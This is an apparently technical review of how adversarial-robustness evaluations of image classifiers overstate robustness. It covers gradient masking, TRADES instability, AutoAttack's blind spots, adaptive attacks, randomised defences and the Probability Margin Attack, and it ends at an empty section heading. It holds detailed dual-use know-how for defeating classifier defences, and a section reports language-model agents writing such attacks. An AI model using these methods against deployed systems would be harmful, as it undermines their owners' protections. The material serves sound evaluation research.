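A comparison with one-step FGSM, the weakest gradient attack, would have raised suspicion. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) plots accuracy under FGSM against accuracy under AutoAttack. The two rise and fall together for networks that don't mask their gradients, but Adv-Interp and FeaScatter stand out with far higher accuracy under FGSM than under AutoAttack.

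The same paper found that PGD could not bring Adv-Interp's accuracy to 0% even with an unlimited budget, although Ma and colleagues had reported that it fooled the model on every image. The outcome of this sanity check therefore seems to depend on how the evaluator runs PGD, and an evaluator who used the better settings would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Catastrophic overfitting after one-step training

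Adversarial training is slow because each training picture needs several gradient steps. Training with FGSM needs only one, but when Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network this way, it had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 90.3%, so FGSM made the pictures easier for it to classify.

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it can happen suddenly. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network using FGSM from random starting points with a budget of 16/255. The network's robustness to seven-step PGD collapsed in the ninth epoch, or pass through the training images.

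Lin links the collapse to training images on which the FGSM step fails to mislead the network. These abnormal examples are rare at first and only slightly distort the decision boundary, but training on them distorts it further, which produces more of them. FGSM relies on the loss rising linearly across the allowed region. Once the loss curves sharply around each image, a single long step can miss an error that several short steps would find.

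A one-step attack can also expose overstated robustness if its examples come from earlier versions of the network. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) saved a network after every epoch of FGSM training, then tested the final network on FGSM examples made on each saved version. With the same attack and the same perturbation budget, the final network did well on its own examples but much worse on those from early versions. Vivek and colleagues concluded that training had taught the network to generate weaker adversarial examples. They propose reporting the lowest accuracy across all the saved versions, which takes little computation because the attack has only one step.

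### Weighting the training pictures: GAIRAT

One-step training changes the attack used in training. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, keeps a multi-step attack but changes how much each picture counts. It treats pictures close to the decision boundary as more important, since an attacker can break them more easily. Its measure of distance is $\kappa$, the smallest number of PGD steps that causes an error. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) writes the objective, in slightly different notation, as

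$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \, L(\theta, x'_i, y_i)$$

Here $x'_i$ is the adversarial version of picture $i$, and its weight $\omega_i$ never increases with $\kappa$. The weights average 1, so in a hypothetical batch of four pictures that need 1, 3, 10 and 10 steps, the weights might be 2.0, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The original experiments counted all pictures equally until epoch 31, when the weights took effect. The resulting network made fewer errors on adversarial test pictures than one trained with standard adversarial training.

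*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that much of the method's reported robustness was only apparent. Its attack multiplies the logits by a positive constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, and then runs PGD. On a network trained only on CIFAR-10, this attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 44%.

The Atzmon network's logits were so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient vanished, whereas GAIRAT's are probably too close together. Training images with small weights do little to make the network separate the correct class from the others, so cross-entropy spreads its gradient over all the wrong classes until the attacker scales up the logits.

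GAIRAT's measure of distance has a related weakness. An image may need many PGD steps because it is far from the decision boundary, or because PGD's gradients are poor around it. GAIRAT gives the image a small weight in both cases, although a better attack might easily break it in the second case.

### Gradient masking in some TRADES runs

TRADES is one of the most widely used variants of adversarial training, and AutoAttack lowered its published result by an ordinary 3.35 points. With other settings it can fail badly. Its training objective is

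$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), p(x')\big)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the network's class probabilities for the altered picture differ from those for the original, whereas standard adversarial training compares the output on the altered picture with the correct label. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

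Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. The two runs below differ only in their random seed. Accuracies are in percent.

| Run | Unaltered pictures | Ten-step PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
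| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

A researcher who trained both networks and used PGD to choose between them would pick the unstable one, which is also more accurate on unaltered images. Under AutoAttack, however, it is only about half as robust as the other. Running Square alone is enough to reveal the problem, because it beats PGD by almost 17 points on the unstable network, and a random search without gradients should not beat a white-box attack by that much. In the regular run, the two attacks give almost equal results.

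Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of settings and called a run unstable if accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. The table shows how many of the ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

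A lower learning rate also helped. With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. The problem was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Researchers commonly use settings in this range, so a single training run can produce a misleading result even with an ordinary design.

The cause resembles catastrophic overfitting. The attack inside TRADES increases the difference between the network's predicted probabilities for the original and altered images, while training reduces it. Training may do so by making the attack's gradients unhelpful. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified the altered training images more accurately than the originals, which is also a warning sign in FGSM training.

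Li and colleagues detect the change during training with the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It estimates how much further the loss could rise from the point $x^k$ where an attack stopped:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \ (x' - x^k) \cdot \nabla_x L(x^k, y)$$

In the cat-and-dog example, PGD's second step ended at (108, 145), three grey levels short of the most damaging corner, (108, 142). The gradient there is about (0.0525, −0.0315), so FOSC is about 3 × 0.0315, or just over 0.09. At the corner, FOSC is zero because no allowed change would raise the loss.

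A high FOSC after ten steps means that PGD stopped where following the gradient could still have increased the loss, which tends to happen on a rugged loss surface. In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply within one epoch while accuracy under PGD barely changed, so a researcher tracking only PGD accuracy would have missed the instability. Some networks later recovered without intervention. Their FOSC fell almost to zero, and their accuracy on unaltered images dropped slightly. Li and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

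### Evaluation habits in 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers on adversarial training report AutoAttack results somewhere, but researchers still use short PGD runs for several purposes. They often save a network repeatedly during training and keep the version that does best under PGD, as Li and colleagues did with ten-step PGD. A paper's final AutoAttack figure can therefore describe a network chosen using a weaker attack. Lin's thesis uses seven-step PGD for its graph of the collapse and has a separate AutoAttack evaluation in an appendix. Durgule's 2026 study of attack trajectories uses only PGD.

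Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both attacks in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. They trained networks with eight methods under the same conditions. The last method, HICAT, is their own. The CIFAR-10 results, in percent, are as follows.

| Method | Ten-step PGD | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 56.25 | 55.45 | 50.67 |
| FSR | 56.69 | 55.51 | 51.74 |
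| SGLR | 57.53 | 56.66 | 52.07 |
| AWP | 57.80 | 57.07 | 51.90 |
| CFA | 57.87 | 56.64 | 51.85 |
| UIAT | 58.66 | 58.05 | 52.17 |
| DHAT | 60.49 | 59.87 | 53.10 |
| HICAT | 61.87 | 61.11 | 54.56 |

Running PGD for five times as many steps lowers robust accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and AutoAttack lowers it by a further 3.8 to 6.8 points. An evaluator who ran PGD for longer and saw robust accuracy level off would wrongly conclude that the attack had found adversarial examples for nearly all the vulnerable images.

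Ten-step PGD overstates robustness most for DHAT and HICAT, the two best methods, so it also exaggerates their lead over the others. HICAT leads MART by 5.6 points under ten-step PGD and by 3.9 under AutoAttack, and it is the best method under both.

PGD and AutoAttack rank SGLR, AWP and CFA in opposite orders, but the three methods are within 0.34 points of one another under PGD and within 0.22 under AutoAttack, so neither order means much. On CIFAR-100 only the two weakest methods change places, and on ImageNet all eight methods keep the same order under both attacks. When the networks are trained similarly and none masks its gradients badly, ten-step PGD seems to rank them well unless they are very close.

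Luo and colleagues also use ten-step PGD alone to measure the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. HICAT has the smallest gap at 2.86 points, compared with 3.51 for DHAT and 6.90 to 10.36 for the others. Because PGD overstates robustness by different amounts for different methods, the 0.65-point difference between HICAT and DHAT might not hold under AutoAttack.

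Other researchers shorten AutoAttack itself. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, uses a shortened version to save computation. As a result, its figures are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the standard version. Two of the shortcuts, using 40 steps and leaving out FAB, come from the evaluation code of another leading CIFAR-10 network, so they have begun to spread.

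The paper justifies using fewer steps by arguing that attacks usually succeed early on vulnerable images and that every network in its comparison faces the same shortened attack. The shortening alone therefore can't easily explain the larger gains reported for the new final layer, such as 5.6 points on one CIFAR-10 network. But two of the CIFAR-100 gains are only 0.4 and 0.8 points, about the size of the error from the shortcuts. Using a quarter of the test set, or 2,500 images, also adds a sampling error of nearly a point, although testing both versions on the same images removes some of it.

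The 0.5-point estimate of how much the shortened attack overstates robustness comes from existing networks that already had leaderboard figures. The versions with the new layer have no such figures, and the layer includes a step that obscures gradients. The attack could therefore overstate their robustness by more than 0.5 points, and the leaderboard comparison would not show this.

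## When a fixed ensemble overstates robustness too

AutoAttack lowers most published robust accuracy figures, but its result is still an upper bound, and on some defences it is far too high. Three of its four attacks, the two versions of APGD and FAB, follow gradients computed through the whole network, so a defence that makes those gradients misleading can stop all three. The fourth, Square, needs no gradients but stops after 5,000 queries per image. It also accepts or rejects each change to the image by comparing two outputs of the network, and any randomness in the outputs makes that comparison unreliable.

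Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't help. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined a defence made of several networks trained to give varied predictions. Its designers had run many attacks, but three were similar to PGD, with ten steps each, and all three failed. The designers reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Three runs per picture lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified picture far away and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, lowered accuracy to 5%, and to 0% with a few repeats.

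Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. An evaluator therefore has to study the defence and then design an attack for it, called an adaptive attack.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, chosen to cover different ideas. Most of the original papers already included an adaptive attack. All thirteen defences proved less robust than claimed under the new attacks, and twelve of the teams that proposed them confirmed the results. Croce and Hein had run AutoAttack on four of these defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

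One defence that fits this description is k-winners-take-all, the method behind the discontinuous Xiao network. In each layer, the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps the largest tenth of the values and sets the rest to zero. If a layer kept only one of three values, (3.0, 2.9, 1.0) would become (3.0, 0, 0). A tiny change to the picture that raised the second value to 3.1 would give (0, 3.1, 0), a completely different signal for the next layer.

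The original paper claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Its evaluation relied partly on adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues considered this weak evidence, because such examples usually work less than half the time even in good conditions.

They began with PGD, using 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin for changes of up to 0.1% of the input. The margin stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again. The gradient describes only the current plateau, so it doesn't show which way the jumps lead.

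A loss shaped like a staircase has the same problem. If it rises by 1 at every whole grey level and is flat in between, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the loss 8 levels above a point is 16 higher than the loss 8 levels below, which gives the right direction. Tramèr and colleagues' final attack uses this principle. At each of its 100 steps, it estimates the average slope around the picture from 20,000 random changes, whose typical size equals the budget. (Their text describes differences in the loss, but their printed formula averages gradients.) The attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained network's to 0.16%.

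AutoAttack had left the Xiao network with 18.50% accuracy. The two evaluations may have used slightly different versions of the network, since they quote different original figures, 52.4% and 50.0%. Much of the difference in their results probably comes from how much each attack searches. The adaptive attack evaluates the network about two million times per picture, 400 times Square's limit, and Square had also been more effective on this network with more queries.

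The defence also made adversarial training useless, because PGD could not reliably find adversarial examples to train on.

Another weakness of a fixed set of attacks is that its adversarial examples have recognisable features. PGD tends to produce pictures that the network misclassifies with unusually high confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest change, such as FAB, produce pictures so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the network's prediction. One of the thirteen defences tries to detect both kinds by adding random noise to a picture and rejecting the picture if the logits change in an unusual way. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

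Tramèr and colleagues changed the attacked picture until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, which made the network's confidence look normal. The altered pictures always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected only 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to such a defence, because it only looks for wrong answers and doesn't account for inputs the defence rejects.

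### A front end that misleads gradient attacks

Discontinuous layers and detectors are unusual enough to make an evaluator suspicious. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced the same kind of failure with ordinary, differentiable parts in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They froze the weights of a trained classifier $h$ and placed a small convolutional network $f$ in front of it, so the full model computes $h(f(x))$. The front end is a standard image-denoising design. A skip connection carries the image past its layers, so the layers only have to compute a correction.

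Boytsov and colleagues then ran adversarial training on the whole model, but updated only the front end. They used a learning rate of about one millionth and made at most one pass through the training images, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes dozens. The front end barely changed the images, and accuracy on images that hadn't been attacked stayed about the same. This training produced strong resistance to gradient attacks on all three datasets and every architecture they tried.

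The table shows accuracy in percent for classifiers that had no adversarial training of their own. ViT is a vision transformer. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The samples contain only 500 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet, so some figures are uncertain by up to nine points.

| Classifier with front end | Unaltered pictures | 50-step PGD | APGD and FAB | Square | PGD that bypasses the front end |
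|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 0 |

Without the front end, PGD reduces the accuracy of all four classifiers to 0% or close to it. With the front end, the first ResNet-18 appears more robust under PGD than any adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack's three gradient attacks together still leave it with 75% accuracy. Square then finds an error on nearly every image. The ensemble reveals that these models are not robust because one of its attacks still works.

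The last column comes from a simple adaptive attack. Since $f(x)$ is almost equal to $x$, the attacker can compute gradients as if the front end were not there:

$$\nabla_x L\big(h(f(x)), y\big) \quad \text{is replaced by} \quad \nabla_x L\big(h(x), y\big)$$

Only the gradient changes, so the attack still has to fool the complete model. It does so on essentially every image with ten steps and five starting points. This also shows that the front end causes the apparent robustness.

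A function can stay close to its input and still have a slope far from 1. For example, an invented front end for a single pixel, $f(x) = x + 0.001 \sin(5000x)$, changes the pixel by at most about a quarter of a grey level, but its slope, $1 + 5\cos(5000x)$, varies between −4 and 6. The slope is negative at about 44% of points, where an attack that follows the gradient's sign moves the pixel the wrong way. Square only uses the model's outputs, so the slope doesn't affect it.

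It is unclear whether the real front end works like this, because Boytsov and colleagues showed that the gradients mislead attacks but not exactly how. They did rule out some simpler explanations. None of the gradients they recorded was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were very small, much as in an ordinary network. The largest and smallest values were 10 to 100 times more extreme with the front end, which is at least compatible with a rippled function.

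Square was less successful when the frozen classifier had been adversarially trained. With a CIFAR-10 classifier trained at a budget of 2/255 and tested at 8/255, the complete model had 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. The two APGD attacks together lowered this only to 92.4%, and FAB lowered it no further. Square lowered it to 41.0%, which a standard AutoAttack evaluation would report. But when Boytsov and colleagues ran APGD on the classifier alone and passed the resulting images to the complete model, accuracy was 15.2%, so the full ensemble had overstated robustness by at least 25.8 points.

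### Random models and purification

A defence can also stop Square by making its outputs random. Boytsov and colleagues grouped three similar networks and used one at random for each query or gradient. Square keeps a change when the margin improves, but the margin may improve just because a different network was used. Three ordinary ResNet-18 networks without front ends, grouped this way, kept 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square, compared with 1% for a single network. PGD still reduced the group's accuracy to 2%, since networks with the same architecture tend to share adversarial examples.

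The front end stops gradient attacks and the randomness stops Square, so a random group of networks with front ends resists all of AutoAttack. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with front ends under AutoAttack and the adaptive attack, both with a budget of 8/255. For the random groups, AutoAttack means APGD with averaged gradients, followed by Square.

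| Training budget | One network, AutoAttack | One network, adaptive attack | Random group, AutoAttack | Random group, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 41.0 | 15.2 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | 56.4 | 32.6 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| 8/255 | 60.8 | 43.6 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

AutoAttack overstates the first group's robustness by almost 73 points. It also ranks the three groups in reverse order, with the least robust first. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at the time scored 71.1%, though that leaderboard doesn't accept randomized models.

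Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built random groups from three different architectures, all adversarially trained and without front ends. These groups had 64% to 67% accuracy under plain PGD but 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, slightly below the individual networks' average accuracy under PGD.

Attacks on randomised defences usually use averaging to deal with the randomness, but they have to average at the right step. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues evaluated mixes the test picture with randomly chosen other pictures and averages the network's outputs. Its designers ran several PGD attacks and averaged the resulting pictures, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the complete mixing procedure in every gradient calculation, which left 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network had without the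 defence.

A fixed ensemble can be stronger than a hand-designed attack. ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that averaged 40 gradients per step, and it lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ME-Net from 50% to 32%. Croce and Hein's fixed attacks lowered accuracy to 26.3% on the adversarially trained version they tested, although they used different test pictures and perhaps a different network.

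Diffusion purification is a more elaborate defence of this type. It adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. Ideally, the adversarial change disappears with the noise. The attacker has to compute a gradient through all the steps, and this gradient is different every time because the noise is random.

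As Talluri recounts, Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that early evaluations of purification had used faulty gradients and had often tested each altered picture on only one random run. With correct gradients and enough runs, the measured robustness collapsed, even for versions that purify a picture several times and take a majority vote. A second evaluation framework, DiffHammer, independently confirmed the result.

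The number of runs matters because an altered picture may fool a randomized model only some of the time. If it fools the model on 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the error, but ten runs have a 97% chance of revealing it at least once. Talluri recommends at least 50 runs.

Evaluators then have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier whose answers varied randomly and that got even unaltered pictures wrong on 5% to 10% of attempts. At 5%, there is a 92% chance of at least one error in 50 runs without any attack. Counting a single error as a success would therefore confuse unreliability with vulnerability to small changes. The average error rate or the majority answer would separate them better. But an attacker who can keep resubmitting a picture needs only one error, so the right rule depends on how people use the model.

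### Signs that an evaluation has failed

An evaluator could have noticed signs of several of these failures. The clearest sign is a black-box attack that lowers accuracy more than the gradient attacks do, as Square did on the front-end models. For comparison, Boytsov and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks without front ends, using a version of PGD that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Accuracies were 53%, 62% and 65% under this version, compared with 42%, 53% and 52% under standard PGD. With a front end on an ordinary ResNet-18, the order reversed, with accuracy at 5% under the gradient-estimating version and 88% under standard PGD.

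This sign disappears when the black-box attack also fails. On the random group with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, the gradient attacks alone left accuracy at 92.4%. Square lowered it by only another 1.6 points, too small a drop to suggest a problem.

Another sign is accuracy that stays above zero at very large budgets. One of the thirteen defences gives every class a binary code and trains a separate network to predict each digit. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to make every picture the same grey. They took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but no properly attacked network could be that accurate at that budget.

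The cause was a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed it and used the margin loss, which lowered accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Trying each wrong class in turn, with five starting points, lowered accuracy to below 5%. The front-end models also failed the large-budget check, even at a budget of 1, which allows any picture. But the four defences with imbalanced gradients passed it in Ma and colleagues' tests, so passing the check is weak evidence that a robustness estimate is accurate.

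If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack was too short. For example, the defence with varied networks was tested by its designers with ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that started at its original value could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. An evaluator can check for this problem by running the attack for longer. Even then, a result that stops changing may be wrong, because that defence's accuracy levelled off at 10% before other attacks reduced it to zero.

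An adaptive attack should also do much better than one that ignores the defence. Against the defence that mixes images, the adaptive attack had left accuracy at about 57% and the other attack had left it at 63.4%, which Tramèr and colleagues considered suspiciously close.

AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random model and suggests a special version. Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss. Following it can also make the evaluation worse, because the special version contains only APGD with averaged gradients and leaves out Square. A model can also trigger the warning without a deliberate random defence. Some networks have random parts switched off during training, and if a programmer forgets to change this setting before testing, the model will be random by accident.

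### Adaptive attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take experts time to design, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could replace this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of it language-model agents could do. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

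| Agent's model | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (22%) |

The paper rounds the last column to 13% and 21%, and in one place gives 9 of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models broke fewer of the research defences, with five for GPT-4o and three each for o1 and o3-mini. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They do show that success on simplified defences did not predict success on real research code, since the model that did better on the simplified defences did worse on the research code.

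### How far AutoAttack is from the truth on ordinary networks

The defences that defeat AutoAttack all contain something unusual. On a network with plain adversarial training, other strong attacks give almost the same figure as AutoAttack. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack, MultiTargeted and PGD with diversified starts give results within 0.05 points of one another. But these are all gradient attacks, so they could all fail on the same images. APGD and FAB also gave the same figure for the front-end model, 92.4%, when its true robust accuracy was at most 15.2%.

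On the Mądry network, Square is almost nine points weaker than the gradient attacks. This is the normal order, so the result is somewhat reassuring, but proof would require a different method.

For small networks, verification can find the worst allowed change to an image exactly. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. When it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the rest of the calculation is linear, and a verifier can solve for the worst change. But a small change to the image can switch some units. If 20 units can switch, there are about a million combinations, and if 100 can, there are about $10^{30}$.

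Branch and bound avoids checking them all. The verifier picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. For each case, it calculates an upper bound on the margin. If the bound is below zero, no adversarial example exists in that case, and the verifier can discard it and all its subcases. Otherwise, it splits that case again.

Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the same search to find adversarial examples instead of ruling them out. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, they concentrated on the cases most likely to contain one, and succeeded on pictures where attacks that search over pixel values had failed. So gradient attacks sometimes miss errors even on networks that have no trick for hiding them.

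In Croce and Hein's evaluation of a certified digit classifier, AutoAttack's figure is 0.64 points above the proven lower bound, so it overstates the network's robustness by at most 64 of the 10,000 test pictures. The best gradient attack alone left accuracy at 94.88%, which is between 0.92 and 1.56 points too high. AutoAttack's closer estimate is mostly due to Square, which left 93.97% by itself.

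These numbers may not apply to large networks. The digit classifier was trained to be easy to certify, which favours simple behaviour around each image and may make it easier to attack thoroughly. Square also beats the gradient attacks on digits, which is unusual. For large CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, exact verification takes too long, and faster proofs usually give lower bounds far below the accuracy under attack. Agreement between strong attacks suggests that AutoAttack's error on ordinary adversarially trained networks is small, but nobody can currently put a tight bound on it.

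## Stronger single attacks and what an ensemble still adds

AutoAttack can take about 9,700 passes through the network for an image it fails to break, while a 100-step attack takes 200. If a 100-step attack gave almost the same robust accuracy, evaluators could avoid most of this computation, at least on networks without unusual defences. In November 2024, Xie and colleagues proposed the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) for this purpose and compared it with AutoAttack on 29 adversarially trained models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard.

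### A margin between probabilities

PMA climbs the difference between the probability of the strongest wrong class and that of the correct class:

$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y$$

Like the logit margin, this loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong, but its gradient is different. Xie and colleagues split that gradient into two parts. One comes from ordinary cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y$, which rises as the correct class loses probability. The other comes from a targeted version, $\mathrm{CE}_t = \log p_{\max}$, which rises as the strongest wrong class gains probability. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

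$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_y \,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} + p_{\max} \,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}_t$$

The logit margin equals $\log p_{\max} - \log p_y$. Its gradient therefore has the same two parts, but with equal weights. Written in terms of the logits, PMA's gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_{\max} \nabla_x z_{\max} - p_y \nabla_x z_y + (p_y - p_{\max}) \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

While the network still classifies the image correctly, the last term pushes the other wrong classes up slightly. This push shrinks as the strongest wrong class approaches the correct one, and is zero when their scores are equal. At that point, PMA moves in the same direction as the logit margin.

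In the earlier example of a failed attack on a ten-class network, the strongest wrong class gets 29% of the total upward push under cross-entropy, 82% under PMA and 100% under the logit margin. Xie and colleagues argue that PMA benefits from leaving part of the push to the other wrong classes, because this gives the attack some freedom to move towards them.

PMA also shares a weakness with cross-entropy. When $p_y$ is close to 1, the cross-entropy gradient and $p_{\max}$, the weight of the other part, are both close to zero, so the whole gradient vanishes. Multiplying a network's logits by 100 could therefore stop PMA as it stops PGD with cross-entropy, whereas the logit margin would keep a usable gradient. PMA would probably also do badly on the Atzmon network, where PGD with cross-entropy had hardly any effect. PMA's success on adversarially trained leaderboard models therefore does not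 show that it resists gradient masking.

### One run in two stages

PMA takes its procedure, including the shrinking step sizes, from Margin Decomposition, which starts each run by maximizing one term of the margin and then maximizes the full margin. Xie and colleagues replace logits with probabilities and use 25 of the 100 steps for the first stage and 75 for the second. The first stage maximizes $-p_y$ in odd-numbered runs and $p_{\max}$ in even-numbered runs.

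By default, PMA makes a single run, and the published algorithm starts run 1 with the loss $-p_y$. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y$, which is positive. Since PMA uses only the signs of the gradient, its first 25 steps are the same as cross-entropy steps. PMA as tested therefore maximizes cross-entropy first and then the probability margin, much like attacks that alternate between losses.

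Most of PMA's settings have little effect on its strength. On six models, three for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, varying the length of the first stage between 15 and 30 steps changed robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points. Halving the weight of $p_{\max}$ in the loss weakened the attack by 0.20 to 0.31 points. The effect was much larger when Xie and colleagues replaced the sign step with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, which raised robust accuracy under PMA by more than two points on all six models.

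They also tested restarts, with a fixed total of 100 steps. Compared with one run of 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.08 points higher with two runs of 50 and 0.23 to 0.46 points higher with five runs of 20, so one long run is the stronger attack at that total. The test does not measure the effect of adding four more full-length runs.

### How much of the gap a single attack closes

PGD with cross-entropy gave higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models. The gap was 2.15 to 3.00 points on nine CIFAR-10 models, 3.15 to 5.51 on eight CIFAR-100 models, and 2.00 to 3.60 on ten ImageNet models. The other two models are mixed classifiers, which combine the outputs of two networks. Their gaps were larger, at 6.90 points for the CIFAR-10 model and 9.24 for the ImageNet model.

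PGD and AutoAttack differ in several ways, and the table roughly divides the gap between their results into three steps. The first replaces cross-entropy with the probability margin in PGD. The second replaces this version of PGD with PMA, which adds the cross-entropy stage and the changing step sizes. The third replaces PMA with AutoAttack. The figures are average reductions in robust accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from Xie and colleagues' results.

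| Models | Change of loss | PMA's stages and step sizes | AutoAttack in place of PMA | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine models | 1.94 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed classifier | 5.47 | 1.06 | 0.37 | 6.90 |
| CIFAR-100, eight models | 3.40 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 4.33 |
| ImageNet, ten models | 1.78 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 2.52 |
| ImageNet, mixed classifier | 8.35 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 9.24 |

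On the ordinary models, better choices within one attack account for about 96% to 98% of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack, and AutoAttack's extra searches account for the rest. Crediting the whole gap to the ensemble would therefore overstate its benefit many times over.

Robust accuracy under PMA ranged from 0.03 points below that under AutoAttack to 0.37 points above it, with a median of 0.10 points above. Xie and colleagues claim that PMA surpasses AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but in their table, accuracy under PMA is lower on two of them and equal on the third. Accuracy can be lower under PMA than under AutoAttack because PMA is not one of the attacks in AutoAttack's ensemble.

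Other single attacks come almost as close as PMA. PMA gave the lowest robust accuracy of any single attack on all 29 models, but its lead over the next best, usually Margin Decomposition or PGD with alternating losses, was never more than about 0.2 points. PMA lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.55 points more than Margin Decomposition, which shares its procedure.

The probability margin has a clearer advantage when Xie and colleagues change only the loss in plain PGD. On ten of the eleven ImageNet models, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.18 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR. On most CIFAR-10 models, the advantage was only 0.1 to 0.25 points. ImageNet's larger number of classes may explain the difference, but the ImageNet models also have different architectures and a smaller perturbation budget.

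### Adding attacks to PMA

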